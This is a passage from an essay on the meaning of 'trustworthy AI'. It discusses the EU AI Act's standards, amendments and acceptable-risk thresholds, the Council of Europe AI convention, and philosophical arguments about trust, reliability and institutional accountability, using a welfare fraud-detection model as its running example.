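Another change could help claimants by letting deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The agency could check whether the model wrongly flags one ethnic group more often, which is hard to do without knowing who belongs to it. The agency must show that other data would not be enough, delete the sensitive data afterwards and keep it from other parties. Keeping it from other parties could make it difficult for an independent auditor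 to repeat the check. The amendment also states that it does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only postponed the problem. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. A tenants' association could criticize the delay for the opposite reason, because it leaves claimants without the protection that legislators had promised for August 2026.

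### Standards that are mostly still drafts

"Appropriate" accuracy and "acceptable" risk are too vague for an engineer to work with, so the EU is relying on harmonised standards to fill in the detail. A provider that follows one has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it has met the corresponding legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard has this effect only after the Commission has checked it against the Act and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

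The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies whose joint committee on AI is JTC 21. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026, one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management for AI providers, and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. The Code of Practice serves as a substitute for them, but following it gives no presumption of conformity.

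To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip the usual final vote if it did well in the enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "an exceptional and temporary measure". Skipping the vote removes one opportunity to object. In a case before the European Ombudsman, the complainant had already questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for the two bodies and the mix of experts on JTC 21.

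The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that JTC 21 declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", although working together could have saved the committee effort. The draft risk standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), shows the difference. It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights but excludes risks to the organisation itself, so the agency could not use it to weigh a family's rent against its own reputation.

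The trustworthiness standard is now a series. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists parts on logging, transparency and human oversight, and CEN-CENELEC have planned a fourth on accuracy. Separate standards cover bias and cybersecurity, so "trustworthiness" in the series title covers less than it does in any of the ethics frameworks.

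The first part, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers the logs that a system must keep automatically. It went to enquiry in May 2026 and is listed for publication on 30 May 2027, six months before the duties for listed high-risk uses begin. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the draft would require the provider to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause, which would help when damage appears late.

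The same draft defines harm as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, which can be societal or economic. It also counts interference that the person doesn't know about. A household may therefore have suffered harm even if it never learns that a model flagged it, which partly addresses Smuha's worry about people who can't complain because they are unaware. But damage to the environment or to critical infrastructure counts only when it can lead to injury or interfere with someone's rights. The draft has no separate category for damage to democracy or the rule of law.

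### Who decides what is acceptable?

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) object to the Act's central idea, which they say equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The Act bans systems whose risks are unacceptable and allows high-risk systems whose residual risk is acceptable, so "trustworthy" comes to mean that an expert, usually one working for the provider, found the risk acceptable. They were writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal, but Article 9 of the final Act still contains the sentence on acceptable residual risk.

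They mainly argue that acceptability is a value judgement. Testing can establish that the benefit model catches 800 frauds and sends investigators to 1,980 honest households, but not whether that is a fair exchange. Experts know more than claimants about the model, but this gives them no special authority to decide how much hardship honest people should put up with. The provider also has an interest in the answer.

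Laux and colleagues further argue that an institution earns trust over time by letting others check its work and answering for its mistakes. An assessment before launch draws a sharp line between trustworthy and untrustworthy systems that doesn't exist in practice. Outside assessors may not help much if the provider chooses and pays them, because they will hope to be hired again. People may also trust a system for poor reasons, such as hearing that a human is involved in the decision, even if that person changes almost nothing.

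The final Act meets some of these objections. Risk management must continue after launch, and the Act adds a fundamental rights assessment that the 2021 proposal lacked. People can complain to an authority and demand an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that seriously affects them. But for most listed uses, including public benefits, providers still assess their own systems. CEN-CENELEC's draft risk standard confirms the main complaint, because it would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

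Defenders of the Act can reply that a law needs a threshold inspectors can check. Inspectors cannot enforce an order to "be trustworthy", and companies should be able to find out in advance what will get them fined. Requiring zero risk would rule out nearly every useful system, and the clerks who did the work before would also fail that standard. Claimants cannot examine a model themselves, so they need some sign that a competent person has done so. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the CE marking required on high-risk systems as a shortcut of this kind, with human regulators overseeing the process behind it.

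This is a good argument for having a threshold, but a weaker one for letting the provider choose it. Suppose one provider lets its fraud model wrongly flag 2 percent of honest claims, and another allows only 0.5 percent. The first model may flag four times as many honest claims as the second, yet an inspector who checks each against its own limit may pass both. By contrast, EU law itself sets the maximum pesticide residues allowed in food. One limit could hardly suit every AI system, but legislators or authorities could set limits for particular uses, and could consult claimants first.

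Meanwhile, Article 82 offers some protection. If an authority finds that a system meets all the Act's requirements but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, it must order the operator to deal with the risk. How much this helps will depend on whether national authorities have the staff to look for such cases, and many of them started work late.

### A treaty with an article on reliability

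The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it. It was still not in force a year after opening for signature.

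Under Article 12 of the Convention, headed "Reliability", governments are to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems "and trust in their outputs". These could include quality and security requirements. The wording mixes a property of the system, reliability, with an attitude of the public, trust. It is also much weaker than Article 15 of the AI Act because each country chooses its own measures.

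The Convention goes further on societal harm than the Act does for ordinary high-risk systems. Governments must ensure that risk assessments consider effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as on human rights, and must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. So in principle, officials would have to ask whether the fraud model leads people to stop claiming benefits they are entitled to. But the duties fall on states, which have some choice in how they apply them to private companies, and the Convention provides no fines.

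### Which demands became binding

The table compares the seven requirements of 2019 with the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

| Requirement in 2019 | What the Act makes binding | What it leaves open or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | A design that lets people monitor, override and stop the system | A particular level of staff knowledge |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, testing, consistent accuracy, cybersecurity | The actual levels of accuracy and acceptable risk |
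| Privacy and data governance | Rules for training and test data; data protection law also applies | Little |
| Transparency | Records, instructions, notice to those affected, explanations of decisions | Publication of full test results |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks of the data for bias | Diverse design teams, consultation of those affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No general duty | Nearly all of it |
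| Accountability | Conformity assessment, incident reports, complaints, fines | Independent audits for most listed uses |

The move into law preserved reliability best, because a provider can measure it and an inspector can repeat the test. It also preserved safeguards for individuals fairly well. Once the rules apply, a tenant whose rent payments stop after a system wrongly flags them will be able to ask for an explanation and complain to an authority, which the guidelines alone could not guarantee.

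Protecting societal well-being remained largely voluntary. The Act encourages codes of conduct on matters such as environmental sustainability and the protection of vulnerable groups, but providers may ignore them. It requires an assessment of effects on society as a whole only for the most capable general-purpose models. The agency must report the groups its model may harm, but no article clearly requires anyone to count the residents of one district who gradually stop applying for housing benefit.

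## Can a machine be trustworthy, or only reliable?

The AI Act promotes trustworthy AI, but some philosophers think that no machine can be trustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the EU's expert group, wrote in 2019 that the group's guiding idea was "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) quote this remark in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* and point out that it does not criticise the quality of AI systems. On Metzinger's view, calling the welfare agency's fraud model untrustworthy is as much a mistake as calling it trustworthy, because neither word applies to machines.

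### Disappointment and betrayal

The objection builds on the distinction between trust and reliance in Annette Baier's 1986 article "Trust and Antitrust". People can rely on a person as they would on a machine. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, could use him as a clock because his habits were so regular. In Baier's sense, people trust someone only when they also count on that person's goodwill towards them, and only then can that person betray them.

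*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses this distinction to make an argument about AI. Suppose a claimant trusts a caseworker to handle a claim properly. The claimant is confident that the caseworker will do so, believes the caseworker is competent, and will suffer if the claim is mishandled. The claimant also expects the caseworker to act from a suitable motive, and the caseworker could betray the claimant. Under "affective" accounts of trust, such as Baier's, that motive is goodwill. Under "normative" accounts, it is a commitment to the claimant, and the caseworker deserves blame for breaking it.

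Ryan accepts that an AI system can meet the first three conditions. Claimants may be confident in the fraud model, it may be competent, and they are vulnerable to its mistakes. But the model feels nothing about the people who depend on it, so it can't act out of goodwill, and nobody can sensibly hold it responsible for a wrong flag. Ryan discusses the philosopher Herman Tavani's example of a robot chauffeur that won't run a red light on the way to a hospital. Tavani imagines feeling let down, but concedes that calling it betrayal would be unfair, because the robot's programming left it no choice.

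A third, "rational" account defines trust as a sensible prediction of what the other party will do, whatever their motives. AI could be trusted in this sense, but Ryan thinks the account describes reliance rather than trust. For example, a sexist employer may treat female staff well only out of fear of legal sanctions. Employees who know this can predict the employer's behaviour accurately, but they would hardly say they trust the employer.

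The example works well for people, but machines have no hidden contempt for anyone, so it is less clear what knowing their motives would add. The employees' practical worry is that the good treatment will end when the sanctions do. Engineers similarly worry that a system will behave well only under test conditions, but they can check this by testing it under other conditions.

Ryan was writing about AI built for specific tasks, and today's general-purpose systems can do far more. Their greater capability doesn't refute the argument, which never depended on AI being incompetent. To refute it, a critic would have to show that a system can care about the people who depend on it, or that it can bear moral responsibility.

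### Who answers for mistakes?

Ryan also makes the practical argument that if people think of the system itself as trustworthy, they may blame it when something goes wrong, which would suit its makers. Ryan imagines a car manufacturer that denies responsibility for a crash because the car made its own decisions. A similar argument came up in the case about Air Canada's chatbot and the bereavement discount. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea.

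But a law can call AI "trustworthy" without shifting responsibility onto it. The AI Act places its duties on providers, deployers and others who deal in AI systems, not on the systems themselves. The word may still affect whom ordinary people blame, though Ryan offers no evidence that it does.

The EU experts partly anticipated the objection when they extended "trustworthy" from machines to the people and processes around them. Ryan agrees that people and organisations can be trustworthy, and objects only to applying the word to the technology itself. Ryan would therefore replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and demand trustworthiness from the organisations that use it.

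That second demand is essential. Robodebt's software worked as specified, so "reliable AI" would have fairly described an unlawful scheme. Condemning the scheme would have required a judgement about the government behind it.

### Obligations without feelings

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reply that theories like Baier's are too centred on humans. We can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer may be yes or no, even if the car has no goodwill. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and argue that artefacts have obligations because they have functions.

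They first consider the philosopher Katherine Hawley's theory that trustworthy people avoid commitments they will not fulfil. A machine's commitments would presumably come from its design. Suppose a company designs a tumour detector that cannot recognise the simplest kind of tumour. The detector does everything its design requires, so on this theory it is as trustworthy as one that finds those tumours. Hawley also accepts that people can be trustworthy by making very few commitments, but a self-driving car that refused every destination would not be trustworthy.

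Simion and Kelp avoid the first problem by distinguishing a *design function*, which comes from what the maker intended, from an *etiological function*, which comes from a history of success. Hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood, and people still make knives because earlier knives cut. Tumour detectors exist because they find tumours, so one that misses simple tumours fails to meet an obligation even if it works as its maker intended. If the two functions conflict, the etiological one takes priority.

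In Simion and Kelp's theory, a system is more trustworthy the more strongly it tends to meet its obligations. The context determines which obligations matter and how strong the tendency must be. They use this to explain why a property belongs on a framework's list, an explanation they think is missing from the lists. A credit-scoring system should be explainable because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their score. They argue that a diagnostic system may owe patients less explanation because laypeople would understand little of it.

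In engineering terms, the bad tumour detector passes verification but fails validation. So in this example, the theory mainly adds validity to reliability, which is a real addition and doesn't require machines to have feelings.

However, a product's history may reveal more about its buyers than about its obligations to other people. If insurers and hospitals kept using the American health algorithm because it predicted costs well, then predicting costs was arguably its function, and it would have met its obligations while passing over sick Black patients. Simion and Kelp could reply that the benefit that counts is better care, but they would need a reason to prefer the patients' benefit to the buyers'.

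One could instead derive a system's obligations from the role it plays. A model that helps decide who gets extra care would then owe patients roughly what a conscientious administrator owes them. This gives a better answer in the hospital case, but only to someone who already has a view of what a fair administrator would do.

### Trust with stated terms

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jacovi, Miller and colleagues describe trust in AI as the belief that a system will uphold a contract. A contract here is any expected behaviour, signed or not, but they insist that people who discuss trust state its terms. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can uphold that contract. Each of the EU's seven requirements could supply such contracts, for example "does not discriminate by race".

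Whether a model can be trusted to be correct depends on the terms of that trust. A user who can't trust a model to be right in general may still be able to tell when it is likely to be right. Suppose a credit model is right about 90 percent of employees and 10 percent of self-employed applicants, and there are equal numbers of both. Its overall accuracy is 50 percent, no better than a coin toss, but a loan officer who knows the pattern can use the model for employees and ignore it for everyone else.

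Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A doctor who trusts a diagnostic program because it has an attractive screen would trust it just as much if it became less accurate. That trust is unwarranted, even if the program is always accurate. To test whether trust is warranted, the researchers suggest measuring people's trust, secretly making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again.

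The welfare agency could try this with closed files. If investigators accepted 90 percent of the normal model's flags and 88 percent of the flags from a deliberately weakened version, their acceptance would have little to do with the model's quality. But accepting a flag is behaviour, and in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish behaviour from trust. Overworked investigators may accept flags they don't trust.

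Using closed files causes another problem, because Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust requires risk. Investigators who know that their work on a closed file can't hurt anyone may be less careful than usual. Jacovi and colleagues doubt many existing experiments for the same reason. Of seven language datasets common in explainable AI research, they thought only two or three involved enough effort and risk for questions about trust to be meaningful.

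The contract theory addresses part of Ryan's concern about responsibility. Its proponents chose the word "contract" partly because it implies that the developer has an obligation. They also concede something to Ryan by using "trust" only when users attribute human-like intentions to the system, and "reliance" otherwise. Whether investigators trust the fraud model would then depend on whether they attribute such intentions to it, which would be an awkward basis for regulation.

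The theory doesn't determine who writes the terms. The agency and its supplier could agree, without giving claimants a say, to flag 2 percent of honest claims, and the model could uphold that contract perfectly. Users can also be wrong about whether a system will uphold its contract, so *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) warns that contractual trust is not automatically appropriate.

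Some terms are also harder to document than others. Jacovi and colleagues matched the EU requirements with the documentation and explanation methods then available. They found several for transparency but none for "fallback plan and general safety", which is close to what AI ethics frameworks mean by safeguards.

### The institution behind the system

When a household loses its rent payment because of a wrong flag, it complains to the agency. This suggests another reply to Metzinger, that "trustworthy AI" is shorthand for trustworthy institutions that use AI. Ryan quotes the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who regards AI as a set of software techniques that should make us and our institutions more trustworthy. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) similarly requires the technology to be reliable and the other agents involved to be trustworthy. Simion and Kelp later answered this paper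 and three other responses to their theory.

Some philosophers would include the machine in the network that people trust. Tavani and Jeff Buechner give the example of an airline passenger who gets bad service and may resent the airline without resenting any particular employee. This suggests that we can have moral expectations of a large group, and they think such a group might include software. Ryan argues from the same example that if passengers resent the airline as a whole, there is no reason to single out its software as something they trust. Similarly, users of the auction site eBay trust the company to deal with fraud but rely on its algorithms to work.

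The Dutch childcare benefits scandal supports the institutional view. Parents could fairly say that the state, including its courts, had betrayed them, and most of their reasons would have remained even if the model had been more accurate.

A well-meaning institution can still buy a model it can't assess, so trustworthy people can't make up for unreliable technology. The word "trust" is also a problem when people have no choice. A traveller who distrusts an airline can often book with another, but housing claimants can't take their claims to a different welfare agency. They are vulnerable whether or not they accept it. Whether someone can stop the agency from doing wrong may matter more to them than whether they trust it.

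### Does the word cover too much?

Other critics worry less about whether the word can apply to machines than about whether it has a definite meaning. In response to the EU experts' December 2018 draft, the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch published *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, with Loi as principal author. The response asked what makes AI trustworthy in addition to being reliable or ethical, and whether the AI or the people behind it should be trustworthy. It also asked how developers should handle conflicts between principles, for example when records that make decisions traceable endanger people's privacy.

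The final guidelines addressed some of this, for example by adding advice on trade-offs. But their three-part definition uses "trustworthy" as shorthand for other demands, so Loi's question about what the word adds remains unanswered.

*Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* (Reinhardt, 2022) records what AI ethics guidelines connect with trust, without starting from a definition. Reinhardt combined the samples from five earlier surveys and added newer documents and some that those surveys had left out, for a total of more than 120 documents, or roughly 100 without duplicates. The documents connect trust with transparency, reliability and safety, but also with environmental well-being, economic growth and women's economic empowerment. No single principle was linked to trustworthiness in all the documents.

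This finding is weaker than it may appear. One unusual document is enough to prevent unanimity, and some guidelines hardly mention trust. Reinhardt gives no percentages, so most documents could still share a core such as safety or transparency. Reinhardt also acknowledges that the sample probably favours texts in English.

The omissions Reinhardt found are more serious. Most guidelines overlook that trust involves uncertainty and makes people vulnerable. They recommend transparency to build trust, although people who fully understand a system have less need to trust it. They treat trust as something a company or government can produce, although people are free to withhold it even from a trustworthy system. Few address how people withdraw trust. The guidelines also contain little about how companies make AI, including the working conditions, the resources it takes and who pays for it, or about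 whether armies might use it.

Reinhardt concludes that "trustworthiness" risks becoming a buzzword, an umbrella term for everything people consider good. Developers can't work with such a term because it doesn't show which principle should give way when principles conflict. Guidelines may also require AI to meet standards of justice and respect for human rights that societies themselves fail to meet. Reinhardt mentions a much shorter list of principles, a fixed order of priority, and giving up the word as possible remedies, but does not choose between them.

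Reinhardt also suggests that we may need institutionalised distrust more than trust. Democracies use checks and balances so that they do not depend on officials behaving well, and binding standards and compulsory audits could provide similar protection with AI. This approach suits the housing claimants, who have no other agency to go to.

According to Zanotti and colleagues, some philosophers think that trust in an AI system begins when its users stop checking it, but UNESCO considers thorough monitoring essential for trustworthiness. Both can be right if someone other than the users does the checking. Most people will never inspect a fraud-detection model, and Loi argues that their trust is well placed only if a more competent and sceptical minority can.

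Researchers use the word loosely too. Mehrotra and colleagues found 235 papers from the two AI ethics conferences that contained the word "trustworthiness", but only 43 of them, or 18 percent, met the criteria for their review. They excluded literature reviews and papers that discuss the need for trustworthiness without defining, measuring or modelling it. Some of the remaining papers base trustworthiness on being able to understand a system, while others base it on proven performance, even if nobody can see how the system works. Mehrotra and colleagues complain that researchers rarely examine who gets to set the criteria for trustworthiness.

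### The charge of "ethics washing"

A vague term can be convenient for companies. In the same 2019 article, Metzinger accused industry of "ethics washing", meaning promoting ethical debate to delay or prevent binding rules. Metzinger had helped draft "red lines" for uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and objected that the group had softened them into "critical concerns". AlgorithmWatch counted 24 business representatives among the 52 experts, compared with 17 academics and five members from civil society.

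Later events count partly against the charge. If the guidelines were meant to prevent regulation, they failed, since the AI Act draws on them and bans social scoring. But the Act left most of the requirement on societal well-being voluntary.

Mehrotra and colleagues describe another form of ethics washing, in which an organisation follows every required procedure without addressing why people distrust it. A binding law doesn't remove this danger, and may increase it by adding procedures. The reviewers accept that compliance can still be a useful starting point, because it helps staff who care about these issues get a budget.

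### A narrow and a broad definition

One response to the buzzword problem is to keep only the two requirements that nearly all the frameworks share. Under this narrow definition, an AI system is trustworthy if it works reliably and safeguards keep the harm it causes within stated limits. Broader definitions, such as the EU's, also require it to be lawful, fair and transparent, among other things.

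*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) comes close to the narrow definition. Ferrario describes trustworthiness as the capabilities a system must maintain to function correctly in its context, and uses this to answer Loi's question to the EU experts about when an updated system stops being the same system. For Ferrario, it remains the same if it has the same technical function, the same trustworthiness criteria and a compatible level of trustworthiness. If an update raised the share of honest claims that the agency's model flags from 2 to 2.1 percent, investigators could probably treat it as the model they knew. At 6 percent, they should treat it as a new one. But someone has to decide which levels are compatible, and the definition would be broader if the required capabilities included fairness, which they could.

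The main advantage of the narrow definition is that people can check whether a system meets it. Suppose the agency uses a program that blocks any order to stop a payment unless the order is signed. If auditors submit 600 unsigned orders and the program blocks them all, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about one in 200. Auditors can also count how many wrongly flagged households missed a rent payment, and measure how long repayment took.

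Auditors can also check many parts of the broad definition, including error rates in each district and whether claimants receive an explanation. Combining the results is harder. Under the EU's definition, one clear failure is enough to deny a system the label, so each additional assessment is another chance to reject a sound system by mistake. Suppose auditors assess the seven requirements separately, and each assessment has a 5 percent chance of wrongly failing a sound system. If these mistakes are independent, about 30 percent of sound systems will fail at least one assessment, compared with about 10 percent if there were only two requirements.

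The narrow definition leaves out different things depending on which harms the safeguards have to cover. The table applies two versions of this definition, along with the EU's definition, to four cases.

| System | Reliable, with safeguards against individual harm | Reliable, with safeguards against societal harm too | The EU's broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fails | Fails | Fails |
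| Accurate face recognition at demonstrations, with quick compensation for false arrests | Could pass | Fails if people stay away | Probably fails |
| Fraud model with prompt payments, trained on data the agency had no right to use | Could pass | Debatable | Fails |
| Accurate fraud model that the agency hides from claimants | Could pass | Debatable | Fails |

The definitions agree about Robodebt, where nothing protected people from false debts. Including societal harm matters for face recognition, because compensating a few people after false arrests does nothing for those who are afraid to demonstrate. In the last two cases, the agency may wrong people without leaving them worse off. A household that never misses a payment has lost no money, but the agency has still used the household's data without permission or concealed a decision from it. We could call this a harm to privacy or to the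 rule of law, but counting every breach of a principle as a harm would make the narrow definition as broad as the other one.

Zanotti and colleagues defend the broad definition because it covers what reliability misses. They accept that trust in AI differs from trust between people, but think the two can share a name because both require reliability and something more, and both involve people who are vulnerable. Their example is systems that detect skin cancer, which match or outperform doctors in tests. But some do worse on dark skin, nobody can reconstruct how the systems reach a diagnosis, and it is unclear who is responsible for a wrong one.

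The narrow definition covers the first of these problems. A detector that often fails on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin, and a test that reports results by skin tone will show it. The other two problems could remain even if the detector made equally few mistakes for everyone, because a patient it misdiagnosed could still have no explanation and nobody to hold responsible. The narrow definition covers this patient only if its safeguards include a way to obtain redress.

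The choice of definition matters less in countries with laws on data protection, discrimination and the right to an explanation. A buyer there could use "trustworthy" in the narrow sense and rely on those laws for the rest. In a country without them, a supplier could advertise a system as trustworthy under the narrow definition even though nobody had checked whether the system was fair or whether the supplier had any right to use the data.
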